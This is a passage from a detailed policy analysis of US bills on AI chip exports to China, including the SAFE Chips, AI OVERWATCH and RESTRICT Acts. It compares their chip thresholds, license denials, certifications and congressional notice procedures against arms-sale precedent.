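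The separate bills gave a better idea of support for the chip measure. S. 3150 had six sponsors from both parties, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. S. 3150 went to the Senate Banking Committee and H.R. 5885 to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, while negotiators from the two chambers worked on a final defense bill. Since only the Senate's version of the defense bill contained the chip measure, the negotiators could leave it out without undoing anything the House had passed.

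On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were again pressing Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. Huang came to Washington on December 3, discussed export limits with Trump and met members of Congress. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out. The White House had been lobbying for more than two months by then, so Huang's visit was probably not decisive. Lawfare attributes the removal to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia.

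Trump announced the H200 decision within days. The defense bill, which left out the GAIN AI Act, became law on December 18, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that members of Congress who wanted tighter limits on China had already turned to the SAFE Chips Act. That bill's limits would apply no matter how many chips American buyers already had.

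## Fixed thresholds and required denial of licenses

To set a fixed threshold, Congress writes a technical limit into the statute and orders the Commerce Department to deny every license application for a chip at or above it, regardless of American orders, prices or delivery times. Under the current rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still approve a chip that exceeds its limits. A required denial would remove that discretion. The senators behind the GAIN AI Act had favored such a limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, but only in a statement of opinion.

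The SAFE Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, and the RESTRICT Act, from House Democrats, would turn that opinion into law for nearly every advanced data-center chip. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do so only for the most powerful and the newest ones. Each bill would eventually let the executive branch change the limits, so its dates matter as much as its chip specifications.

### The SAFE Chips Act

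Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act (S. 3374) on December 4, 2025, with two more senators from each party. Lawmakers had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill a day earlier. The sponsors presented the new bill as support for the president, saying it would codify "President Trump's current AI chip limitations" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025). On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, a decision the bill would have reversed.

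Under the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a license for any "advanced integrated circuit" going to a foreign adversary country, and deny every application for one, starting on the day of enactment. The adversary countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill takes this list from a defense procurement statute, so BIS could not drop China from it by editing a regulation, as it might have been able to do under the GAIN AI Act.

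The ban also applies to companies in other countries if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in an adversary country. Nvidia could not ship H200s to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but it could ship them to a company that had moved its headquarters out of China and had no Chinese parent, regardless of who founded it or invested in it. A Chinese company could still rent H200s in a Malaysian or American firm's data center, since the bill controls only exports and transfers of chips. BIS would have to address renting through its own rules, as it tried to do in November 2026.

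A chip is advanced if it meets any one of six numerical tests. The table runs the H20 and the H200 through them.

| A chip is advanced if it has | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | No (2,368) | Yes (15,832) |
| TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more | No (2,368 and 2.9) | Yes (15,832 and 19) |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more | No (2,368 and 2.9) | Yes (15,832 and 19) |
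| Memory bandwidth of 4,100 GB/s or more | No (4,000) | Yes (4,800) |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | No (900) | No (900) |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth of 5,000 GB/s or more combined | No (4,900) | Yes (5,700) |

The H200 meets five of the tests, while the H20 meets none. The H20 falls short by only 32 points of TPP and 100 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit of 4,100 gigabytes per second makes sense only as the H20's own figure plus a small margin, not as a judgment about how much bandwidth is dangerous. The GAIN AI Act's limit was only 1,400 gigabytes per second.

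The threshold would therefore leave BIS free to license the H20, refuse it or charge for it, as it did in 2025. It would also leave Nvidia little room to improve the chip. Under the SAFE Chips Act, a successor could gain about 1 percent in TPP and 2 percent in memory bandwidth before it became illegal to sell.

Huawei's chips already exceed the H20 in total processing performance (TPP). The 910B has a TPP of 5,120 and the newer 910C has 12,032, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The H20 still has faster memory than the 910C, whose bandwidth is 3,200 gigabytes per second, so Chinese companies might want it for running trained models. But offering it to Beijing would give a president little leverage, and less as Huawei's chips improve.

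Besides setting numerical thresholds, the bill covers any chip that BIS classifies under its main control-list entries for AI chips, and any that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one of those. Nvidia's H20 is a cut-down version of the H100, which is covered by those entries, so an official who wanted to ban the H20 could call it substantially similar. The sponsors plainly didn't intend this, since their summary describes the bill as covering chips more powerful than those already licensed for adversary countries.

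A larger gap is that the bill orders Commerce to deny applications but does not cancel licenses that BIS has already granted. This did not matter when the senators wrote the bill, because in December 2025 there were no H200 licenses for China. Since then, American officials have approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). BIS licenses normally last four years, and the SAFE Chips Act, read literally, would let Nvidia keep shipping under existing licenses unless the administration revoked them.

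### What happens after 30 months

Commerce could not have changed the definition for the first 30 months after enactment, a period that would have covered most of the rest of Trump's term. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, described the bill as a block on loosening the rules for that period.

After that, Commerce could change the technical limits by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules. It would first need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments that decides which foreign companies go on BIS's main trade blacklist. At least 30 days before publishing the change, it would have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The briefing would have to explain:

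- why the change is in the national interest
- how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies and China's military and cyber capabilities
- how the United States would keep its lead in computing power

Congress could not vote on the change unless it passed a new law. The committee vote is also a weak check, because the committee's members come from departments whose heads all serve under the president. The Defense Department might object to a higher limit, but the president could tell it to agree. The summary from Ricketts's office says that after 30 months the executive may update the limits "as it sees fit".

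Raising the six numbers might not be enough to exempt the H200 from the ban. The bill bans anything in BIS's control-list entry for AI chips, whatever the numbers are, and the H200 would still be in that entry. BIS would probably have to rewrite the entry as well, or argue successfully that its power to change "technical parameters" covers both the numbers and the entry. BIS could rewrite the entry on its own authority, so this step would mostly add paperwork rather than delay.

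### Restricted chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) on December 18, 2025. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) had no lasting ban on any chip. After an initial freeze, BIS could have licensed even a full Blackwell chip once it had notified Congress. On January 21, 2026, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that added a class of restricted chips for which BIS must deny every license. Banks and Warren, who had led the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate bill on April 30 that kept this class, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) (S. 4456).

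Under S. 4456, a data-center chip is restricted if it has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21. The limits are lower for any chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026", which is restricted at a TPP of 4,800, at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Chips below these limits but above the thresholds for covered chips could still go to China after notice to Congress.

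The figure of 21,000 comes from BIS's January 2026 rule, which made it the upper limit for case-by-case review. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) described the bill as codifying important security requirements from that rule. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19, is below both limits, as is AMD's MI325X. The limits therefore don't block what Trump had already approved, but they are meant to prevent him from going further.

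The density test keeps Nvidia from getting around the ban by dividing a Blackwell chip into smaller ones. A quarter of a B300 would have a TPP of about 15,000, less than an H200's. But its density would still be about 37, so BIS would have to deny a license to export it.

The lower limits for newer chips are aimed at companies that design new products to fit just under 21,000. BIS could license a chip with a TPP of 20,000 if Nvidia had started selling it in November 2025, but would have to refuse an identical chip introduced in 2027. Even a renamed H200 might be illegal to sell, depending on how officials read "first marketed", which the bill doesn't define. The only fairly powerful chips a president could offer China are therefore those that were on sale by the start of 2026, and their number will shrink as their makers stop producing them.

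However, S. 4456 has no memory test for restricted chips. Suppose Nvidia made a new chip with the H20's computing power and density but twice its memory bandwidth. BIS could license the chip under S. 4456, though it would have to notify Congress, while the SAFE Chips Act would require BIS to refuse the license. S. 4456 therefore still allows licenses for chips that, like the H20, combine limited computing power with high memory bandwidth.

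A limit of 21,000 TPP also separates the H200 from Blackwell less sharply than the gap in TPP implies. A B300 has almost four times the TPP of an H200, but a buyer can make up much of the difference by buying more H200s, which are cheaper. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared whole training systems. It found that Chinese companies could use H200s to match the best American systems for about 50 percent more money. With the B30A, the half-size Blackwell that Trump had declined to approve a month earlier, the extra cost would have been about 20 percent. S. 4456 would ban the B30A and leave the H200 available, which might raise a Chinese company's costs without keeping it from building a comparable system.

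The comparison depends on whether American developers use their Blackwells to train models with four-bit numbers. The H200 can only calculate with eight bits or more. Khan and colleagues found no evidence in late 2025 that companies were using four-bit arithmetic at scale to train leading models. If that changed, the line between the two classes of chips would matter much more, because H200 systems would, by their estimate, have only 20 percent of the price-performance of B300 systems, instead of about 70 percent.

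### Canceled licenses and an open-ended freeze

Unlike the SAFE Chips Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel existing licenses on the day of enactment. This would apply to every license BIS had issued for a covered chip to a company in a country of concern or to its subsidiaries abroad. It would almost certainly include licenses for the H20. Khawam described the H20 as a chip that the memory test might capture, but its memory bandwidth is well above the bill's threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second.

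The bill provides no period for winding down sales and no compensation. It also doesn't require buyers to return chips they have already received, so canceling licenses would mostly affect chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered. If an intermediary still owned the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong, it would need a new license to sell them to a mainland company. It's unclear whether a company that already had its chips would still have to meet the security conditions of the canceled license.

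BIS would then have to reject new applications for covered chips within one business day of receiving them. This freeze would last until 14 days after the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to set out a plan for winning the AI race, assess what access to American chips would do for China's military, and compare Chinese chip production with that of the United States and its allies. It would also have to determine whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American designs. David Sacks's case for selling depends largely on the answer.

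S. 4456 sets no deadline for the strategy, and neither did the original House bill or the version Mast offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The executive would therefore decide how long the freeze lasted. Officials could draft the strategy while Congress was still voting and file it on the day the bill became law. Nobody outside the executive would have to approve it, and the bill doesn't require the strategy to favor or oppose sales.

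The freeze would be short if Commerce filed the report promptly. An exporter could apply again 14 days after the filing. BIS could send the application to Congress the same day and grant the license 30 days later, for a total of 44 days. The total would be 74 days if the notice fell in the summer, when the bill doubles the waiting period. An administration that opposed sales could keep the freeze in place for years by never finishing the report.

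S. 4456 makes the strategy somewhat easier to complete than the original House text did. The House text required the Treasury Department and the US Trade Representative to take part and assigned the assessment of Chinese chip production to the Director of National Intelligence. S. 4456 drops the requirement for Treasury and the Trade Representative, and only requires Commerce to coordinate with the director. It also requires a calculation of what China could do with only its own chips, but just "to the extent feasible".

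Under S. 4456, BIS could not change the definition of a covered or restricted chip until 24 months after Congress received the strategy. Any change would then have to pose "no adverse impact" on national security and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency group that handles disputed license applications. BIS would also have to consult the two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy at least 30 days before the change took effect.

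That last condition is stricter than anything in the SAFE Chips Act. An official would struggle to show that letting China buy Blackwells had no adverse impact. A president who had made a compute deal with China could argue that the deal as a whole made the United States safer, because China had accepted verifiable limits in return. Congress could object, but the bill gives no one the power to overrule the finding, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) keeps most such decisions out of the courts.

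A president might withhold the strategy as a bargaining tool, offering to file it and reopen H200 licensing if China accepted limits on computing power. But each month of waiting for better terms would also delay when BIS could license more powerful chips, and China might reasonably conclude that it would benefit from waiting.

### The RESTRICT Act

House Democrats introduced an alternative on the same day as Mast's bill. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led 13 colleagues in proposing the RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879), which would block the H200 and more powerful chips (Roy, 2025, *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*). It was not among the bills the committee approved on January 21. Mast's bill received only two votes against it, so most of the committee's Democrats evidently chose to support it.

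The U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) defines the chips it covers by reference to BIS's control list instead of setting numerical thresholds. It covers data-center chips that the list classified as advanced on January 1, 2025, before Trump returned to office, and any that are functionally equivalent or substantially similar to them. BIS therefore can't loosen the bill's limits by rewriting the list. Chips that did not exist on that date had no classification, so on a strict reading the bill would cover them only if they were similar enough to older ones. A court would probably not exempt a more powerful successor for being too different, though.

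The old list had no memory criterion, so a new chip with the H20's computing power and much faster memory would fall outside the RESTRICT Act unless officials decided it was similar to a listed chip. The table shows how the bills would treat this chip and others.

| Chip | SAFE Chips Act | RESTRICT Act | S. 4456, after the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | BIS decides | BIS decides | BIS decides after notice to Congress |
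| H200 or MI325X | Denied | Denied | BIS decides after notice to Congress |
| B30A or B300 | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| New chip with the H200's specifications | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| New chip with the H20's computing power and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Denied | BIS decides, unless the chip is "similar" | BIS decides after notice to Congress |

The RESTRICT Act would apply to more countries than the SAFE Chips Act. BIS would have to deny licenses for companies based in any country that was under an American arms embargo at the start of 2025, which covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iraq and Haiti. BIS would also have to require licenses for a much longer list of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but could grant them. American companies that met security standards could ship chips to their own data centers in those countries without a license.

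The bill is weaker on Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS would have to deny any license for a company with a Chinese parent, but the bill requires a license only for exports to the longer list of countries, which leaves out Singapore and Malaysia. Only BIS's own rules require licenses for Chinese subsidiaries there. If BIS repealed those rules, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could buy H200s without a license. The SAFE Chips Act would prevent this by writing the license requirement for such companies into the statute.

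BIS could revise the RESTRICT Act's definition after 24 months, without an interagency vote, if the change had no adverse impact on national security and BIS had consulted the two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand. The section would expire five years after enactment, while the SAFE Chips Act and S. 4456 have no such provision. Unless Congress acted, the executive would then regain the powers it has now.

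### When discretion would return

President Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. The next table shows when the executive could first change the limits under each bill. The date for the AI OVERWATCH Act assumes that Commerce files its strategy on the day of enactment, which is the best case for a president who wants to ease the limits. Each day of delay in filing would make that date one day later.

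| Bill | Waiting period | If enacted on the day of introduction | If enacted on December 31, 2026 | Last start date that leaves Trump any discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act | 30 months from enactment | June 4, 2028 | June 30, 2029 | July 20, 2026 |
| RESTRICT Act | 24 months from enactment | December 18, 2027 | December 31, 2028 | January 20, 2027 |
| H.R. 6875 as introduced | 18 months from the strategy | June 18, 2027 | June 30, 2028 | July 20, 2027 |
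| S. 4456 | 24 months from the strategy | April 30, 2028 | December 31, 2028 | January 20, 2027 |

Every bill would have left Trump some time to change the limits before his term ended if Congress had passed it immediately. He would have had about seven months under the SAFE Chips Act and about thirteen under the RESTRICT Act. Delay has reduced that time. If the SAFE Chips Act became law at the end of 2026, its 30 months of fixed limits would end more than five months into the next president's term.

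S. 4456 would leave Trump almost no time for the larger forms of relief. If it became law on December 31, 2026, and Commerce filed the strategy immediately, BIS could propose new limits 20 days before he left office. If Commerce took a month to write the strategy, the decision would pass to the next president. Trump could still license H200s in the meantime, subject to notice. By early December 2026, a shorter ban was more likely. Congressional leaders had agreed on a ban of at least 18 months for the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

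Under the SAFE Chips Act, the next president could raise every limit in the summer of 2029 after one committee vote and a briefing. Under the RESTRICT Act or S. 4456, the next president could act from the first day in office but would have to find that the change would not harm national security. A Chinese government that wanted large concessions would have good reason to wait for the next president.

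### Do fixed limits age badly?

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that technology changes faster than statutes. In a statement quoted by ArentFox Schiff, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the H200 decision by arguing that export controls should evolve with technology. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the H200 belongs to a chip family Nvidia first released in 2022 and has since replaced. On this view, a law that treats the H200 as a frontier chip would already be outdated when it took effect.

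The H200 was becoming outdated more slowly than that suggests. Khan and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H200's generation. Developers had used each recent generation to train leading models for about four years. By that measure, the H200, released in 2024, would stay useful until about 2028, though Nvidia has since moved to a new generation roughly every year, which may shorten that period.

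However, the critics would have a better case by the time discretion returned. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown an average of 4.2-fold each year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). At that rate, it would grow about 36-fold during the SAFE Chips Act's 30 months. A chip just over the limit would be far less remarkable by the end of that period, but BIS would still have to deny a license for it.

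The method for calculating TPP could also become outdated, and the SAFE Chips Act and S. 4456 fix it in law along with the limits. The B300's TPP of about 60,000 is based on four-bit arithmetic. With eight-bit numbers, which Khan and colleagues considered a fairer basis for comparison in 2025, it would be about 40,000. Because a chip's highest score counts, adding a number format that few customers use could push a chip over a statutory limit without making it much more useful. A chipmaker could avoid this by checking the law first.

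Khawam objects more generally that a ban written for one moment can outlive its reasons because Congress rarely repeals laws. He would prefer notice and review even for the most powerful chips, which would let a president quietly withdraw a proposed sale after learning that Congress opposed it. He also thinks timing a ban to expire as the current administration leaves office shows distrust and invites resistance.

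The administration's reversals in 2025 justified that distrust. No new chip had appeared by July to make the H20 safer than it was in April, although officials could explain each reversal as a response to new technology. If the SAFE Chips Act had become law the day it was introduced, BIS could not have approved any of the H200 sales that followed. The Act would have made less practical difference than the nearly 900,000 approvals suggest, because Beijing blocked most of the deliveries.

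Fixed limits would also let the executive tighten controls but not loosen them. BIS could still refuse licenses for chips below a limit that turned out to be too loose, since none of the bills requires an approval, but only Congress could loosen an overly strict limit before the waiting period ended. Supporters of tight controls can easily accept that risk, nearly all of which would fall on a president trying to negotiate with China. For the next two years or so, I expect another sudden reversal to be a greater danger than an outdated limit, but that judgment gets harder to defend with each year a limit stays in place.

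Another criticism is that per-chip limits do little to restrict how much computing power is exported in total. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) argues that export rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping each chip a generation behind. For example, 1,000 B300s have a combined TPP of about 60 million, roughly the same as 25,000 H20s. The SAFE Chips Act would forbid exporting the B300s even to a single data center under permanent inspection, but it would let BIS license any number of H20s to buyers who had agreed to no inspections.

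## Notice to Congress before a license is granted

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) license the H200 after an initial freeze, but BIS would first have to explain each sale to two committees of Congress and wait at least 30 days. The committees could not refuse a license themselves. The bill could still stop some sales, mainly because of what officials would have to certify in writing before the 30 days began.

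The procedure applies to "covered chips", which include nearly every modern AI chip for data centers. A chip is covered if it is on BIS's control list for AI chips, closely resembles one that is, or meets any of the numerical tests in the later GAIN AI bills. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) put the threshold at the H20's capabilities, but much weaker chips also meet the bill's memory test. BIS would have to refuse licenses for the most powerful and newest of these chips, so notice matters mainly for the H20, the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

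### One license for Tencent

Suppose Nvidia asks BIS for permission to send 150,000 H200s to Tencent. BIS approved that many Nvidia and AMD chips for Tencent between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Under S. 4456, the Senate bill, BIS would coordinate with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If it wanted to approve the sale, it would send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee:

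- Nvidia's application and the proposed license, including the number and specifications of the chips, the end user and every condition
- four certifications about the effects of the sale, with the analysis behind each one
- a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips

The Director of National Intelligence could add an alternative assessment. This would give intelligence agencies a way to disagree with Commerce on paper.

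If the committees received everything on March 1, BIS could grant the license on March 31. The wait doubles to 60 days for anything BIS submits between July 10 and September 7, a period that includes Congress's August recess. Submitting everything on July 10 instead of July 9 would therefore move the earliest date for granting the license from August 8 to September 8.

BIS could not avoid the procedure by issuing a general license, which lets exporters ship without applying individually. But the bill doesn't limit how many chips one license may cover, so a single notice could cover all deliveries to Tencent over a license's usual four years.

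### What an official would have to certify

The later versions of the bill require four certifications. H.R. 6875 as introduced had three, and its test for American supply was stricter.

| Subject | H.R. 6875 as introduced | S. 4456 and the June 2026 House text | Could an official truthfully sign for Tencent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities | The same, and the US government has no information that the buyer does so | No |
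| US supply | No harm to the supply of chips for Americans, and enough memory and other major parts to meet all American demand | No harm to the defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and parts for Americans | Perhaps, for chips already made |
| Installed computing power | No harm to the US lead | No harm to US technology leadership or the US lead | Probably not, if the chips go to mainland China |
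| National security | Not required | No harm | A matter of judgment |

The bill's military certification is the hardest to sign because it covers the buyer's conduct as a whole, including past conduct that no license condition can change. For a sale to Tencent, an official would have to certify that safeguards ensure the company "has not, does not, and will not" support the Chinese military, directly or indirectly, with or without these chips. BIS's January 2026 rule already requires a narrower certification from the exporter that the chips won't go to military users. Nvidia could try to meet that condition by having Tencent keep the chips in a separate, guarded data center.

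The later versions also require that the US government have "no information indicating" such support. The Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so the government does have such information. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are also on the 2026 list. The four companies were approved for 272,000 chips, about 31 percent of the total. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. An official could have signed for them at the time without contradicting the list, but the government may already have had the information that later led it to list them.

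A large cloud company that wasn't on the list would still be hard to certify. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, and its laws require companies to help with state intelligence work. BIS would have to explain how the license conditions dealt with both. The certification also covers surveillance, and Chinese cloud companies commonly work for local governments. Alibaba's City Brain system, for example, analyzes footage from traffic cameras for Chinese cities. A foreign manufacturer with a data center in China would be much easier to certify.

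Mast's June 2026 amendment would also require the Defense Department to report annually on how China's military uses AI, including how it exploits access to American chips. Each report might contain new information that rules out another buyer.

The supply certification became easier to sign as the bill changed. Under the original text, an official would have had to certify that memory and other major parts were plentiful enough to meet all American demand, so a general shortage of high-bandwidth memory would have blocked every sale. Under the later text, the certification concerns the effect of the particular license. An official could reasonably argue that releasing H200s already in Hong Kong would not reduce the supply for American customers, but that argument is weaker for H200s that Nvidia has yet to make.

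The certification on installed computing power would be difficult to make. The 150,000 H200s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.4 billion. Installing them in China would increase China's total and leave the American total unchanged, so the US lead would shrink, whether measured as a ratio or a difference. The bill sets no minimum, so read literally, this test would block the sale of even one working chip.

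An official who wanted to approve the sale could describe its effect as too small to matter. The certification applies to each license separately, so BIS could approve a very large number of chips through licenses that each looked minor. FDD Action, a national security advocacy group, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The endorsement cites Chris McGuire's estimate that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies had asked BIS for permission to sell China 3.4 million chips.

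The official could also argue that Tencent would otherwise buy Huawei chips, so China's total computing power would hardly change. David Sacks makes the same argument for selling chips to China in general. The argument holds only if Huawei has chips to spare, but China's shortage of computing power suggests that Tencent would use all the chips it could get from both suppliers.

A third argument depends on the phrase "nationally installed". If Tencent put the H200s in Malaysia, the chips would arguably count toward Malaysia's computing power rather than China's. American officials reportedly required most of the approved H200s to stay outside mainland China, so this reading could apply to many real sales. Tencent's engineers could still use the chips over the internet, which would defeat much of the purpose of the certification.

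An administration that supports H200 sales could sincerely certify that they don't harm national security. But an official who read the military certification carefully couldn't sign it for a sale to Tencent, and because there is no waiver, that sale would have to stop.

Nobody outside the executive branch would enforce this reading. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would submit the certifications, and BIS would have to coordinate with the other departments but would not need their consent. The committees could question a certification but not reject it, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps most licensing decisions out of the courts. The president could also replace an official who refused to sign. The best protection against a false certification is probably the embarrassment of having the Defense Department's public list contradict it.

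These tests would also affect a compute deal. If China accepted a verified cap on its total computing power, an official might truthfully certify that the deal as a whole protected the American lead. Inspections could provide some of the required safeguards for the future, but they would not change what the government already knew about Tencent. A president who followed the text would therefore have to offer the chips to other Chinese buyers, and few large ones might qualify.

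### Why Congress cannot simply say no

Congress cannot take the seemingly easier route of letting its committees vote on each license, because the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of control in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives passed a resolution reversing their decision. The immigration law of the time let either chamber do this alone.

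The Court held that the resolution was legislation because it changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and go to the president, who may veto it. Congress therefore can't give officials a power by statute and then let one chamber or a committee cancel their individual decisions.

Mast's bill relies on a joint resolution of disapproval, which becomes law only if the president signs it, lets it become law without a signature, or vetoes it and Congress overrides the veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Since BIS answers to the president, the resolution would usually target a sale the president already supported.

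The versions of the bill differ on how Congress would use this power:

| Version | Joint resolution to block a license | Fast-track vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | No clause | No |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Yes | No |

Congress can pass a law against a particular export at any time, even without the clause missing from S. 4456. Under that bill, however, it would have no way to force a vote. The original House bill included a Senate procedure from a 1976 arms export law. If a committee doesn't act on a resolution within 10 days, senators can move to take it away from the committee, and the Senate then decides by simple majority after limited debate. Without that procedure, Senate leaders can decline to schedule a vote, and opponents can filibuster, which normally raises the requirement to 60 votes.

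The fast track was weaker in the House, where a resolution got priority only after a committee had approved it. The chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee could therefore have stopped one by never bringing it up. Mast would probably have been willing to bring one up, but a later chair might not. According to Faisal, the version in the fiscal 2027 defense bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses.

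Even with a fast track, 30 days would be very little time to override a veto. The Constitution gives the president 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a measure, which comes to 11 or 12 calendar days. If the president used all of them, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about the eighteenth day and then vote to override the veto before the thirtieth. On June 5, 2019, senators introduced resolutions to block a group of arms sales. The Senate failed to override President Trump's vetoes 54 days later, on July 29.

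The summer extension in Mast's June text does not solve this problem. It lengthens the wait for a license to 60 days, but a joint resolution must still become law within 30 days to count under the bill. If BIS sent its notice on July 10, it could not grant the license until September 8, but the resolution would have to become law by August 9. Congress could still pass an ordinary law after that date. The mismatch looks like a drafting mistake, which the sponsors could fix by changing one number.

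### What happened with arms sales

Mast modeled the procedure on the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed major American arms sales since 1976. The act generally requires 30 days' notice to Congress, or 15 for sales to NATO members and some other allies. It originally let the two chambers block a sale without the president. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution instead.

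Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the act and that none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when Congress passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. But Reagan had removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package to win votes, so Congress changed the sale even though it failed to block it. Counting only successful resolutions leaves out this kind of influence.

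Congress has most of its influence before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a proposed arms sale in confidence 20 to 40 days earlier. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings and raise concerns about the buyer. The chair or senior minority member of a committee can also place a "hold" on the sale. A 2020 inspector general's report, quoted by Khawam, found that the department "generally will not formally notify an arms transfer" while a hold is in place. Senator Robert Menendez used this power to delay a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey for years.

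A hold has no legal force, and the executive honors it partly to avoid public fights and to keep Congress from writing stricter laws. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The act's only remedy was a joint resolution.

The Arms Export Control Act also lets the president skip the waiting period for congressional review by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration used that power for about $8 billion in arms sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, and Trump vetoed all of them. Members of both parties then threatened to abolish the emergency power, but they did not stop the sales.

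The AI OVERWATCH Act has no emergency exception, so a president could not skip the 30 days as Trump did in 2019. Khawam thinks this is defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. The president could still ignore a hold, as happened in 2025, because the bill creates no informal process and gives holds no legal force. Khawam argues that writing holds into the law would probably be counterproductive, because they work when both branches choose to cooperate, and making them binding could raise the same constitutional problem as the resolution in *Chadha*.

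Congress may resist chip sales to China more strongly than most arms sales. Arms buyers are usually U.S. partners, whom members of Congress may hesitate to offend, while China has far fewer defenders in either party. But Khawam points out that informal review needs an executive branch that accepts it, and the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to restrain an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. BIS might send the committees a complete notice without discussing the sale with them first, which would leave them 30 days to study a sale that officials had spent months preparing.

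### What notice would add to existing disclosure

Congress can already learn about chip licenses after they are decided. H.R. 1316, which Trump signed in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to send Congress an annual report on license applications. For each application it covers, the report must name the applicant and end user, describe the item, estimate its value and give BIS's decision. It must also include the results of checks on how buyers used controlled goods.

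The detailed part of that report covers only buyers that are in countries under an American arms embargo and on one of two BIS lists, its main trade blacklist or its list of military end users. A license for a company that appeared only on the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, as Tencent did, would be counted in the overall statistics but not listed individually. The law also keeps the details confidential, and an annual report can arrive long after a shipment has left.

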